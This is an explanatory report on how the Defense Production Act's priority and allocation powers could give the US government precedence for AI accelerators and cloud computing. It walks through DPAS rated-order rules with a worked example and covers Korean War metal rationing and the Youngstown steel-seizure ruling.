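# Using the Defense Production Act to give the US government priority for AI chips and computing

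## What the Defense Production Act is, and which chips are at issue

*The Defense Production Act of 1950*, which the U.S. Congress passed in the first months of the Korean War, is the main federal law through which a president can direct private industry for national defense. Its best-known power lets the government require a company to fill its order ahead of other customers' orders. The Pentagon uses that power every day for weapons and their parts. The Act's wording does not limit the power to weapons, so the government could in principle use it to get priority for the chips that train and run AI models. As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force under a stopgap law that extends it only to December 11, according to the trade group ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026).

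### Where the Act came from and what its titles do

During World War II, the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942 let the executive branch put military contracts ahead of private and export deliveries and divide scarce materials among factories. Much of that authority lapsed after 1945. When war broke out in Korea in June 1950, the Truman administration wanted it back, and the Defense Production Act became law on September 8. Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a history written for the Congressional Research Service (the research arm of Congress), describe a much broader law than the present one, with seven titles, four of which let the president requisition property, cap wages and prices, settle labor disputes and restrict credit. Congress let those four lapse in 1953, leaving three. As a result, the Act no longer contains a power to take property, including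 chips, outright.

Section 101(a), in Title I of the act, lets the president require a company to perform contracts that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before its other work, and require a capable company to accept such contracts. The government uses this priority power through rated orders, which carry a government rating and take precedence over unrated ones. The same section gives the president the allocation power, which lets him divide materials, services and facilities among users on whatever conditions he thinks necessary.

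Title I has fairly few limits. Priority does not reach employment contracts, so a president could not use it to make a chip engineer work for the Pentagon. The Act gives no authority for wage or price controls unless Congress passes a joint resolution. Under section 101(b), a president who wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would disrupt the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship." The statute requires these findings only for controls of that kind, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents them as a condition on all of Title I. A president would therefore need to make the findings to ration accelerators, the chips built for AI calculations, across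 the whole economy, but not to issue an ordinary priority order for accelerators.

Section 102 also bans hoarding. Once the president designates a material as scarce, nobody may accumulate more of it than they reasonably need, or buy it to resell above the prevailing price. It is unclear how that rule would apply to a hyperscaler (a company running very large data centers, such as Amazon or Microsoft) that is buying chips for buildings it has not finished.

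Title I only lets the government redirect what industry already makes, while Title III lets it pay industry to make more. Under Title III, the president can guarantee loans, lend directly, buy goods or commit to buying them, subsidize producers, and install government-owned equipment in private factories. In October 2026, the Department of Energy announced plans for up to $150 million in Title III money for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). The Defense Department has used the title more broadly, agreeing in July 2025 to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earths mining company, although the Congressional Research Service points out that the statute does not explicitly authorize share purchases. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, and the Defense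 Department asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone.

Title VII contains the Act's definitions, its expiry date, and several powers that support the other two titles. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from companies, by subpoena if necessary. The government could use it to find out how many accelerators each company holds. Section 707 protects companies from liability for damages that result from obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A chipmaker would rely on this section if it missed a commercial delivery because a rated order came first. Section 708 lets competitors cooperate under government-approved "voluntary agreements" and gives them a defense against antitrust claims.

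A report that a president has "invoked" the Act may therefore refer to a mild step. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* covered a memorandum of June 11, 2026, in which Trump found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs." This wording comes from section 708, under which such a finding allows talks with industry but does not by itself require any company to deliver anything.

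### What counts as "national defense"

Every major power in the Act depends on the phrase "national defense," so its definition determines how far the law reaches. In 1950 the phrase covered the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies concerned with defense, plus the military aid program of 1949. Nicastro (2024) described the definition's later expansion in testimony before a House subcommittee. By 1992 it covered programs for military and energy production, military assistance to foreign nations, stockpiling and space. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations in 2009.

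The result is section 702(14). National defense now means programs for:

- military and energy production or construction
- assistance to any foreign nation, either military or for critical infrastructure
- homeland security, stockpiling and space
- "any directly related activity"

The section also covers emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. It defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based," whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, including economic security and public health.

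The list doesn't mention AI, but a Pentagon program to build or run military AI systems fits under military production, and a program to defend power grids or banks against AI-driven hacking could fit under critical infrastructure protection. Neenan and Nicastro explain that, under a 2012 executive order, the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security must determine in writing that a program promotes the national defense before an agency can use Title I for it. Which secretary decides depends on the subject, so for a military AI program, the official who wants the chips would also make this determination.

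Critics see this breadth as the Act's central fault. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the law has become a general-purpose tool of economic intervention that presidents of both parties use to subsidize favored industries. Much of this complaint is fair, since recent administrations have applied the Act to baby formula, clean energy technology and refineries. But Congress made each expansion of the definition by amendment, and presidents then used the broader authority.

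### What a declared emergency changes

A president can use the Act to issue priority orders without declaring an emergency, though many people assume otherwise. Section 101(a) requires only that the president deem the contract necessary or appropriate, and section 101(d) directs agencies to write rules for using the power "under both emergency and nonemergency conditions." The Defense Department places about 300,000 rated orders in an average year, nearly all of them for routine purchases, according to Nicastro. The Department of Homeland Security reported 120 in 2022. A House bill pending in 2026 would limit the priority power to declared emergencies and disasters.

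A declaration does matter for Title III, where it removes checks on spending. Normally, before the government buys goods or subsidizes a producer under section 303, the president must determine in writing that:

- the item is essential to the national defense
- industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help
- the proposed action is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need

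The president must also notify two congressional committees of the shortfall. If total spending to address it would exceed $50 million, he must give the committees 30 days' notice, and Congress must authorize the excess by law. The president can waive all these requirements during a national emergency declared by the president or Congress. The waiver would be nearly essential for a project to expand chip production, because $50 million would cover little of the cost.

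Even here, the president can get the same waiver without declaring an emergency, by personally determining that action is needed to avert a shortfall that "would severely impair national defense capability." Biden used the waiver authority in February 2023 and Trump used it for a series of energy projects in April 2026, so it is hardly a last resort. Similar rules apply to loan guarantees. Oddly, for direct loans, section 302(b) requires the president to make extra findings only during a declared emergency.

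So an emergency declaration over AI would mainly help the government spend money on future supply, since it already has the power to get priority for existing supply.

### How an AI chip becomes a working machine

A long chain of companies produces AI hardware, so the effect of a rated order would depend on where in that chain the shortage was.

The chain starts with a design company, whose engineers lay out an accelerator's circuits in a set of files. The company usually owns no chip factory, so it sends the files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Over several months, the foundry builds up the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon called wafers. Meanwhile, a memory company makes high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips and connecting them vertically. An accelerator needs this memory close by because its calculating circuits can process data far faster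 than ordinary memory can deliver it.

In advanced packaging, a plant mounts the accelerator and its memory stacks side by side on a base with extremely fine wiring, so that they work as a single part. A shortage of packaging capacity or memory can delay finished accelerators even when the foundry has wafers to spare. Server assemblers then mount the packaged accelerators on boards and fit them into racks with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. The racks provide compute, meaning usable computing capacity, only once a data center operator has installed them in a building with enough electricity to run them.

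| Step | Main firm, late 2026 | Home country | Other large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia | United States | AMD, Broadcom, Google |
| Foundry | TSMC | Taiwan | Samsung |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | South Korea | Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | ASE, Amkor |
| Server assembly | Foxconn | Taiwan | Quanta, Wistron |
| Data center | Amazon | United States | Microsoft, Google |

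American firms lead at both ends of the supply chain, and Asian firms lead in the middle. A firm's home country is only a rough guide to where it does the work, since TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona and Foxconn assembles servers in Mexico and the United States. Still, Nvidia relies on factories abroad for most of what it sells, and if it received a rated order, US law would have much less power over those factories than over Nvidia.

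Title III is also limited to "domestic sources," which for a critical technology means businesses that do substantially all of the contracted work in the United States or Canada, or in some cases Australia or the United Kingdom. They must also buy substantially all of their components from businesses of the same kind. The definition depends on where the work is done and does not mention ownership, so a TSMC plant in Arizona could perhaps qualify. It seems much harder for a finished accelerator with South Korean memory and Taiwanese packaging to qualify.

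### New chips, computing time and models

"Priority for AI" could mean that the government wants new chips, time on machines already running, or the use of a particular AI model. The Act fits some of these requests better than others.

New chips are the easiest case legally, because the Act's definition of "materials" includes components and products, and an order for accelerators is much like the orders for electronic parts that the Pentagon already places. But even with priority, the government would have to wait for factories to make the chips, and would then need a data center to put them in. The customers who had expected those chips would not get them on time.

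Computing time is available almost at once because the machines already have power and cooling. Taking it is more disruptive, though, because somebody else is probably using the machines, and a hyperscaler would have to stop or delay that customer's work. The legal argument also takes a few more steps, because the Act does not mention cloud computing. Its definition of "services" does include any effort needed for the use of a "critical technology item," and a critical technology is any technology that the president designates as essential to the national defense. If the president designated AI accelerators, the government would have a good argument that renting them out is a service under Title I. It could also argue that data centers are "facilities," which the Act defines to include buildings and services relating to their use.

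A model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, set by training, and the software that runs it. Developers mostly sell access as a service, in which the customer sends a request and machines that the developer owns or rents compute the answer. If those machines are overloaded, a government customer could want its requests handled first, which would be a claim on computing time. But the government might instead want a copy of the weights to run on its own machines, or a version of the model without some of the developer's restrictions. It would not need priority over other customers for this, because copying a file takes nothing away from them. The dispute would be over whether the president's power to require "acceptance and performance" of a contract extends to making a company supply something it has chosen not to sell.

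## How a priority order works, step by step

The Act states the priority power in a few lines. The working rules are in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), a Commerce Department regulation (15 CFR Part 700). For most orders, a buyer at a federal agency writes a rating on the order, and the supplier has to work out which customers' work to delay, without any action by Commerce.

In this hypothetical example, a factory in Ohio makes 100 server power supplies a week. Its production line is down for refitting until Monday, April 5, and it has promised the first 400 units after that to a cloud company, for delivery by April 30. On Monday, March 1, the factory receives an Army order for 200 power supplies for the servers of a radar command post. The Army needs them by April 16.

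### Who may put a rating on the order

The Army's buyer can rate the order because of two delegations. In a 2012 executive order, the president delegated the priority power over industrial goods to the secretary of commerce. Commerce then authorized five agencies to use it: the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for much of the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the part of Commerce that runs the system, chose these five because they buy industrial goods for defense programs most often. Anyone else needs permission to start a rated order.

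The order must also support an "approved program," meaning one that already has the required written determination. There were 50 of these in March 2025, according to *Defense Production Act*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Commerce publishes a list of programs with a symbol for each. The Army's buyer uses A7, for electronic and communications equipment. The list has no entry for AI, but a military AI system might fit under A7 or the Pentagon's "miscellaneous" symbol, C9.

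The Pentagon has additional restrictions on rating orders for computers. A Department of Defense (2002) manual, last amended in 2018, allows its buyers to rate a computer only if it is integral to something the military needs for operations, for logistics, or for research, production, testing or construction at government-owned sites. This allows ratings for servers at a radar post but not for payroll servers. The manual also bars ratings for finished goods that are common in commercial markets, need little modification and are readily available. This exclusion would not cover accelerators during a shortage, because they would not be readily available.

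A defense contractor that wants to use a priority rating to buy a "super computer" for itself needs written approval from a senior Pentagon official. The Pentagon's manual defines a supercomputer as equipment within 10 percent of the fastest machines available for general use. This definition is hard to apply to AI clusters, which buyers can make as large as they can afford. Pentagon officials told GAO in 2025 that they were updating the manual, mainly to explain better how contractors pass ratings on to their suppliers.

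### What the order contains and how soon the factory must answer

A rated order needs four things:

- the rating, here DO-A7, which combines the priority level with the program symbol
- a required delivery date
- the signature of a person authorized to sign rated orders
- a statement that this is a rated order "certified for national defense use" and that the supplier must follow the DPAS rules

"Immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count as delivery dates. The date must also reflect when the buyer needs the goods, because a buyer may not use a rating to get them earlier.

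The Code of Federal Regulations gives a supplier 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, so the factory has until March 22. It would have 10 for a DX order. If the factory rejects the order, it must give its reasons in writing.

The agency can set much shorter deadlines when an order is for emergency preparedness, which mostly means protecting civilians from disasters. It can demand an answer within six hours if the disaster has already happened, or 12 hours if it is imminent. The rules count man-made events as hazards along with natural ones, so an agency responding to a large cyberattack could perhaps require a cloud provider to answer within six hours, though delivery could take longer.

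### When the factory must refuse, and when it may

The factory has to accept a rated order, even if it has already promised its output to the cloud company, unless one of the exceptions applies.

However, the factory must reject a delivery date it cannot meet. It must also reject a date for a DO order that would interfere with a DO or DX order it has already accepted, or a date for a DX order that would interfere with a DX order it has already accepted. In each case, it must offer to fill the order on the earliest date it can manage.

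A supplier may also choose to reject an order, as long as it treats its customers alike, if:

- the buyer will not or cannot meet its regular terms of sale or payment
- it does not supply the item or perform the service
- it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years
- the buyer is a company that makes the item or performs the service itself
- accepting would violate another Commerce rule or order under the Act

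The second of these grounds helps determine whether the government can make a company supply a new product, a question tested by the 2026 dispute with the AI developer Anthropic. The own-use ground could matter for hyperscalers that design AI chips for their own data centers. If such a company had sold none of these chips in the previous two years, it could decline to sell any to the Pentagon. If it had sold some, it would have to accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of production it had sold in that time, whichever was greater. But if it rented out time on the chips, it would have trouble using the same ground to refuse a rated order for computing time.

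Commerce can override both the mandatory and the optional refusals, because each list applies only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce."

### How the order moves other work aside

The factory must make the Army's power supplies before the cloud company's because it can't otherwise meet the Army's date. The cloud company's last units will now be ready on May 14, two weeks late. If the factory could have met both dates, it would not have had to change anything, because a rating entitles the customer only to on-time delivery, even when that delays lower-ranked customers.

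On March 15 the Air Force orders 100 power supplies from the factory, due by April 9. They are for Sentinel, a new intercontinental ballistic missile, and the order has a DX rating. The factory must accept it even though it has already accepted the Army's order. The Army will get half its power supplies on time and the other half on April 23, a week late. The factory must immediately tell the Army about the delay, the reason for it and the new delivery date. The cloud company's order is delayed by another week.

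| Week | Original plan | After the Army's DO order | After the Air Force's DX order |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 5–9 | Cloud company | Army | Air Force |
| April 12–16 | Cloud company | Army | Army |
| April 19–23 | Cloud company | Cloud company | Army |
| April 26–30 | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| May 3–7 | Open | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| May 10–14 | Open | Cloud company | Cloud company |
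| May 17–21 | Open | Open | Cloud company |

The rule also applies to finished goods. If the cloud company's power supplies had been boxed and on the loading dock, the factory would have had to divert them to a rated order that it could not otherwise fill on time. An agency can also add a rating to an earlier unrated order, or raise a DO rating to DX, and the higher priority applies from the day the supplier gets the notice. So an agency already waiting for accelerators would not need to place a new order to get priority.

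DX ratings are deliberately scarce. Under the Department of Defense manual, the secretary of defense must personally approve each DX program. The program must be of the highest urgency, need a much shorter schedule, and be harmed, or about to be harmed, by having only a DO rating. The manual also instructs officials not to seek a DX rating for prestige. A 2023 list from the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) includes the Trident, Minuteman III and Sentinel missiles, the B-2 bomber, the president's aircraft and helicopters, the missile defense system, and several programs identified only by number. An ordinary AI purchase would start with a DO rating and would wait behind any of these programs that needed the same part.

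### When two orders have the same rating

Suppose that on March 22 the Department of Homeland Security also orders 100 power supplies for a program to protect critical infrastructure. The order has a DO rating and a delivery date of April 23. The factory cannot meet that date without further delaying the Army's order, so it must refuse the date and offer April 30, which would again delay the cloud company's order.

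Orders can also conflict after a supplier has accepted them, for instance when a machine breaks down. The supplier then fills orders of equal rating by required delivery date. If two are due on the same day, it fills the one it received earlier first. It does not consider which order is more important. GAO reports that during the pandemic, more than 10 companies with rated orders sought the same scarce respirator fabric at once, and their ratings gave none of them priority over the others. The same thing could happen if several agencies rated their orders for accelerators.

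If Homeland Security cannot wait until April 30, it can ask for "special priorities assistance." Suppliers can ask for it too. The applicant sends a form to the agency that placed the rated order, which tries to solve the problem before passing it to Commerce. The applicant has to show that the need is urgent and that it has made a reasonable effort to solve the problem itself. Pentagon officials also check whether a substitute would do and whether existing stock could cover the gap.

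Commerce might find Homeland Security another supplier, or get the Army to accept some of its power supplies later and record the deal in a "letter of understanding" that everyone involved has agreed to. If nobody will give way, Commerce can issue a directive, a binding instruction that takes precedence even over DX orders. When the formal scheduling rules don't resolve a conflict, officials decide whose program matters more. The Pentagon usually settles purely military conflicts itself, normally by the operational urgency of the final product. Under the manual, conflicts with other agencies go to the president's national security adviser.

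### How the rating passes to suppliers

The Ohio factory buys controller chips for its power supplies from a chipmaker in Texas. Flow-down requires the factory to put the Army's DO-A7 rating on its order for the chips that will go into the Army's units, and the Air Force's DX rating on its order for the chips that will go into the Air Force's units. The chipmaker must then do the same with its own suppliers, and so must each supplier down the chain. Each order must include all four elements.

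The factory cannot use the rating to get chips for the cloud company. It may put rated and unrated chips on one purchase order, but it must list the quantities separately, and only the rated chips get priority. It also may not order more rated chips than it needs, except to meet the chipmaker's minimum order. It can leave the rating off purchases under $125,000 (or half the federal threshold for simplified purchasing, if that is higher) if the chips will arrive on time without it.

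If the chips will not arrive in time, the factory must use any it has in stock. It then has 90 days to place a rated order to replace them. That order can have a DO rating at most, even if the original chips went into a DX order.

Ratings flow down automatically to orders for parts that go into the finished product, packaging, services, and the supplies that keep a factory running, but not to orders for new machinery or a bigger plant. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists "computers when not used as production items" among the things that need separate permission, which probably makes a large difference for AI. A company building servers for the Army would pass the rating to its accelerator supplier. An AI laboratory with a rated contract to run models for the Army would probably have to apply for permission before using the rating to buy accelerators for its own data center.

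Ratings also have no legal force abroad. When Commerce revised the rules in 2024, the Pentagon had arrangements with 16 countries under which it could request priority from their companies. South Korea and Japan were among them, but Taiwan was not.

Even inside the United States, flow-down works less well than the rules suggest. Defense and health officials told GAO that their program offices and contractors do not always understand how a rating applies along the supply chain. The National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, said its members had seen ratings fail to reach lower-level suppliers, partly because vendors did not know they had to pass them on. GAO did not measure how often this happens. Chip and server companies that sell mainly to commercial customers would presumably know less about the rules than these suppliers, who serve the Defense Department, the system's most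 experienced user.

### Price, penalties and appeals

The factory may not charge the Army more than it would charge for a comparable unrated order, or impose different terms, but it does not have to give a discount. If a shortage has doubled the market price of power supplies, the Army pays the doubled price. Under the manual, Pentagon officials may also consider extra compensation such as premium pay.

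Willfully breaking the rules is a crime, punishable by a fine, imprisonment or both. GAO gives the fine as $10,000, an amount that dates from 1950, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has proposed raising it to $100,000. Either fine is small compared with a large order for AI hardware. The risk of prison and the wish to keep the government as a customer probably matter more to companies. Section 707's liability shield protects companies that comply.

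A supplier that thinks an order causes it exceptional hardship can ask Commerce for an exception. Commerce has 25 working days to respond, and the supplier can appeal a denial within 45 days. In the example, a request the factory filed on March 22 might not get an answer until April 26, ten days after the Army's delivery date. GAO notes that a rating does not guarantee delivery on a given date, so a supplier can do everything right and still be late.

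### Which department controls which goods

Commerce's system is one of six. *Defense Production Act* (Russell, 2025), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, described how the 2012 executive order divides the priority and allocation powers among departments.

| Department | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Agriculture | Food, livestock, and the distribution of farm equipment and fertilizer |
| Energy | All forms of energy |
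| Health and Human Services | Health resources |
| Transportation | Civil transportation |
| Defense | Water |
| Commerce | Everything else |

Chips, servers and data center buildings come under "everything else," but the electricity to run them does not. An agency that wanted priority for a data center's power would have to go through the Energy Department. The department's August 2026 order, *Priorities and Allocation Program*, allows for extra checks on such requests because of the "significant consequences" of intervening in energy markets. *Priorities and Allocation Program* also describes a March 2026 executive order that lets the secretary of energy use some of the powers formerly delegated to the secretary of commerce, without needing Commerce to act. That may make it easier for one department to handle both the hardware and the power for an energy project.

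### Whether cloud computing can carry a rating

A priority order can probably cover cloud computing. Like the Act, the DPAS rules cover services without mentioning cloud computing. Since 2024 they have defined services to include any effort needed for the use of an "industrial resource," which covers almost all materials and facilities under Commerce's control. Running servers for a customer seems to fit that definition. Under this wording, the president would not first have to designate accelerators as a critical technology. The earlier text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* also supported covering cloud computing, since its definition of an "item" included any "process, or service."

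A cloud provider could object that Commerce may not apply the rules to communications services covered by a separate 2012 executive order. That argument might protect the network links between a data center and its customers, but it looks weak when applied to the computing itself.

The delivery date could cause more difficulty. Many cloud contracts let the customer use machines whenever it likes, but under the DPAS, each order placed under such a contract must have its own delivery date, and the order counts as rated only from the day the supplier receives it. An agency would therefore have to order computing for set dates, such as 2,000 accelerators from May 3 to June 30, rather than claim priority whenever it logged in.

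### How often agencies use ratings

GAO found that five agencies placed over 2.5 million ratings from fiscal 2018 through fiscal 2024. The Pentagon placed about 300,000 a year, or about 2.1 million in total. The Energy Department placed 412,204, all but four of them through its nuclear weapons agency. Homeland Security placed 1,536, Health and Human Services placed 82, and Commerce placed 13.

The Pentagon's figure is a rough estimate based on the number of prime contracts it awarded, so it appears to leave out the rated orders that contractors then placed with suppliers. Agencies also generally do not know whether a company delayed other customers to fill a rated order. Many ratings probably delay no one, since a plant that makes only missile parts, for example, has no commercial customers. A rating on scarce accelerators would be more likely to delay other buyers.

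### Allocation: dividing the supply itself

Priority orders work through one supplier's schedule at a time. With allocation, Commerce decides how much of something goes to which use. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions* permits this only when priority orders cannot meet defense needs, or when relying on them would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the ordinary economy. Commerce has three instruments:

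- A set-aside makes a company reserve goods or capacity for rated orders that have not arrived yet. Commerce could tell an accelerator company to hold back a tenth of next quarter's output.
- A directive makes a company do something or stop doing it, such as switching part of a data center from one use to another.
- An allotment fixes the maximum quantity for a particular defense use, for example 5,000 accelerators for one Air Force program.

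Commerce must first write a plan covering what it will allocate, whose supply it will take, how long the measure will last and how the measure will affect the civilian market. It must spread the burden fairly among suppliers and may not ration goods at the retail level. Companies must comply as far as they can and may not raise their prices in response.

To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, Commerce also needs findings under section 101(b) that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would cause civilian hardship. Under the regulation, the secretary of commerce makes the findings in writing and sends them through two White House advisers to the president, who must approve them.

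Accelerators would probably pass the first test during a serious shortage. The second test depends on how many the government wants. If it needed a few thousand out of millions, it could get them through priority orders with little effect on other buyers. The second test becomes easier to meet as the government's share grows, because taking a large share through priority orders would leave some customers with nothing while others lost little.

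It is less clear whether the government would have to make the findings before dividing up computing time in data centers. The findings apply to a "material," and the government could argue that rented computing is a service. But the regulation's definition of materials includes services "ancillary to the use" of a material, which might well describe renting out accelerators.

Agencies rarely issue allocation orders. Under the Energy Department's 2026 order, any allocation request is "extraordinary" and must involve senior leaders. GAO found only one allocation order from fiscal 2018 through fiscal 2024, the president's April 2020 order on scarce medical supplies. Health officials used it to make two companies sell them a shipment of imported masks. FEMA officials told GAO that this was the first time the United States had used an allocation order for finished products. Earlier orders had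 controlled raw materials so that manufacturers could get what they needed.

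## The Korean War: rationing steel, copper and aluminum

During the Korean War, the government used the Act's allocation power to divide the country's steel, copper and aluminum among weapons makers and civilian manufacturers. This is the only time it has used the Act to ration industrial materials across the whole economy. Officials chose rationing because priority ratings alone had failed during World War II, and they copied the rationing system that had worked in that war.

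### How priority ratings lost their value

Priority ratings do not limit how much anyone can order. They work when a material is slightly scarce, because even the last customers in line get most of what they need. But if a mill can make 100 tons of copper a month and has top-rated orders for 150, the ratings cannot determine which top-rated customers get the copper, and customers with lower ratings get none. Every military buyer then has a reason to seek a higher rating, which makes the problem worse.

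This is roughly what happened in the early 1940s. According to *Resource Management*, a history written for FEMA (Reed, Dickson and Hodge, 1984), the Army and Navy started with ten grades of "A" ratings and an "AA" rating for emergencies. So many orders received the top grade, A-1, that officials split it into ten. They later split AA into five and added an AAA rating, which buyers used for more than 60,000 orders. Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, the agency in charge of war industry, wrote that ratings "tend to depreciate as paper money does" during inflation.

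Suppliers never got to many low-rated orders, so the military ran short of ordinary items such as tents. Highly rated orders also disrupted each other. A factory that stopped half-finished work for a more urgent order lost the time it had spent setting up, and a third order could then displace the second. The Army eventually allowed these interruptions only when the new order's delivery date was truly urgent.

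In June 1942 the War Production Board tried dividing up the metal itself, requiring every factory to apply each quarter for the metals it needed. This created a huge amount of paperwork. Worse, the board could not tell which weapons each factory's metal would go into. If it cut a factory's copper, it did not know which ships or planes would be late, or how much steel other factories would no longer need.

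The Controlled Materials Plan fixed this by dividing metal among programs, such as shipbuilding, instead of among individual factories. It took full effect on July 1, 1943. The U.S. Naval Institute (1943) listed fourteen "claimant agencies" that received metal each quarter. These included the War and Navy Departments, but most were not military, such as the Office of Civilian Supply and the National Housing Agency.

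Reed and colleagues give the plan and new government-funded metal plants part of the credit for the sharp rise in war production in 1943 and 1944. They also think the plan's timing was lucky, because war orders began to fall just as labor was becoming a more serious bottleneck than metal.

### The first controls of the Korean War

Truman made little use of the Act until China entered the war in late November 1950. He then declared a national emergency and created the Office of Defense Mobilization under Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric. Bell explains in *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, a history for the Army War College, that Wilson oversaw nineteen agencies but wanted to disturb civilian life as little as possible. He promised that industry would make more cars in 1951 than it had in 1948.

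At first, officials cut civilian use of metals by fixed percentages. The National Production Authority, part of the Commerce Department, ordered a 15 percent cut in copper for non-defense uses in January and February 1951, and a 20 percent cut in March. It also cut civilian zinc by 20 percent and nickel by 35 percent for the quarter, Time magazine reported. Carmakers expected to build 10 percent fewer cars because they had no practical substitute for copper in radiators.

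Defense manufacturers relied on a confusing set of temporary priorities. In *Red gold*, a study of copper during the war, Dorn (2025) concludes that these lighter controls were so inadequate that officials had little choice but to bring back the Controlled Materials Plan.

### How the plan divided the metal

The revived plan began on July 1, 1951. As an invented example of how it worked, suppose the mills expect to produce 1,000 tons of aluminum in one quarter.

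The manufacturers in each program estimate how much aluminum they need by using a bill of materials, which lists the metal that goes into each unit of a product. Each agency adds up the estimates for its programs and submits a claim. Officials then compare the claims with the expected supply and cut them until the totals match.

| Program | Claim (tons) | Allotment (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | 500 | 420 |
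| Navy ships | 200 | 170 |
| Atomic energy | 60 | 60 |
| Civilian goods | 540 | 350 |
| Total | 1,300 | 1,000 |

Officials do the same for steel and copper. Because they know how much of each metal every program needs, they can cut a program's allotments of all three together, so that a shipyard does not receive steel it cannot use for lack of copper.

Next, the agencies pass their allotments down to manufacturers. An aircraft company might receive 200 of the 420 tons. If it buys its wing parts from another company, it might pass 50 of those tons to that supplier, which can then order that amount from a mill. Neither company can use the allotment to order more than its share.

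This is why allotments did not lose their value the way ratings had. Officials could give every order a top rating, but they could not allot more than 1,000 tons without seeing the shortfall in their own figures. An agency that wanted more metal for one program had to take it from another of its programs or persuade officials to cut another agency's share.

The remaining 350 tons went to civilian manufacturers. When the plan started, these companies had no allotments and had to "scramble for the metals that are left over," as Time put it. According to Bell, they could not compete with defense companies for metal, which undermined Wilson's promise to protect consumers. Wilson therefore extended the plan to civilian manufacturers.

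Small users had a simpler procedure. Scientific laboratories could certify their own needs for up to five tons of carbon steel, half a ton of alloy steel and 300 pounds of stainless steel per quarter, according to Physics Today's *NPA Priority Aid for Labs* (1951).

### What happened to production

By the second quarter of 1952, military deliveries were worth $8 billion, six times the rate of June 1950. Factories were making more than 800 military aircraft a month, about three times as many as in 1950.

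Civilian industry lost some metal but kept operating, partly because the government was also paying to increase the supply. The Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* reports that annual aluminum production grew from 720,000 tons in 1950 to 1.5 million tons in 1954. It is therefore hard to say how much of the military buildup was due to rationing and how much to new capacity.

Rationing steel, copper and aluminum also did nothing to relieve other shortages. By the summer of 1951, manufacturers faced a 22-month backlog for machine tools, the equipment that cuts and shapes metal parts, so a company with plenty of steel could still be unable to make jet engines. Officials had to draw on the national stockpile for tungsten, which manufacturers needed for armor-piercing ammunition.

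### Truman's seizure of the steel mills

A labor dispute posed the greatest threat to the steel supply. The steelworkers' contracts expired at the end of 1951, and the union agreed to postpone a strike while a federal board studied the dispute. In March 1952 the board recommended a raise of 26 cents an hour. The companies refused to grant it unless they could raise prices by $12 a ton, far more than federal price controls allowed. The union then called a strike for April 9.

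On April 8, Truman ordered the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning. Congress took no action, but the companies sued.

Truman could have tried to use several laws. The Act then included Title II, which let the government requisition equipment and take land and buildings through condemnation, a court process for acquiring property. The government's lawyers said this was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. The Selective Service Act of 1948 let the president seize a plant that failed to fill a mandatory military order, but the government had not followed the procedure in that law. The Taft-Hartley Act, a labor law, allowed court orders delaying a strike for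 up to 80 days. The government argued that the union had already achieved as much by voluntarily delaying its strike for 99 days.

Truman instead relied on his constitutional powers as president and commander in chief. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* on June 2, 1952. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither provided it. Being commander in chief did not let Truman take private property to stop a labor dispute from halting production.

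Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, less certain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with Congress's wishes. He put the seizure in the last group because Congress had passed laws on when the government could take over property, and Truman had followed none of them. In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants to prevent strikes.

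### What the ruling means for a chip factory or data center

Under *Youngstown*, a president generally could not take over a chip factory or data center just by declaring that the country needed it. The president would need a law that allowed the seizure, and the Act would be even less useful for this than it was in 1952 because it no longer includes Title II, which Congress formally repealed in 2009.

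Congress can still allow such a seizure under the ruling. Black wrote that Congress "can authorize the taking of private property for public use." A law like the 1948 Selective Service Act would give a president a much stronger case for taking over a chip factory that refused a mandatory order. It would help less in taking over a data center whose owner was filling every order.

*Youngstown* also does not block rated orders for chips, because Congress authorized such orders in Title I of the Defense Production Act. Baker (2021) argues in *A DPA for the 21st Century* that people often mistake the Act for a power to nationalize industry.

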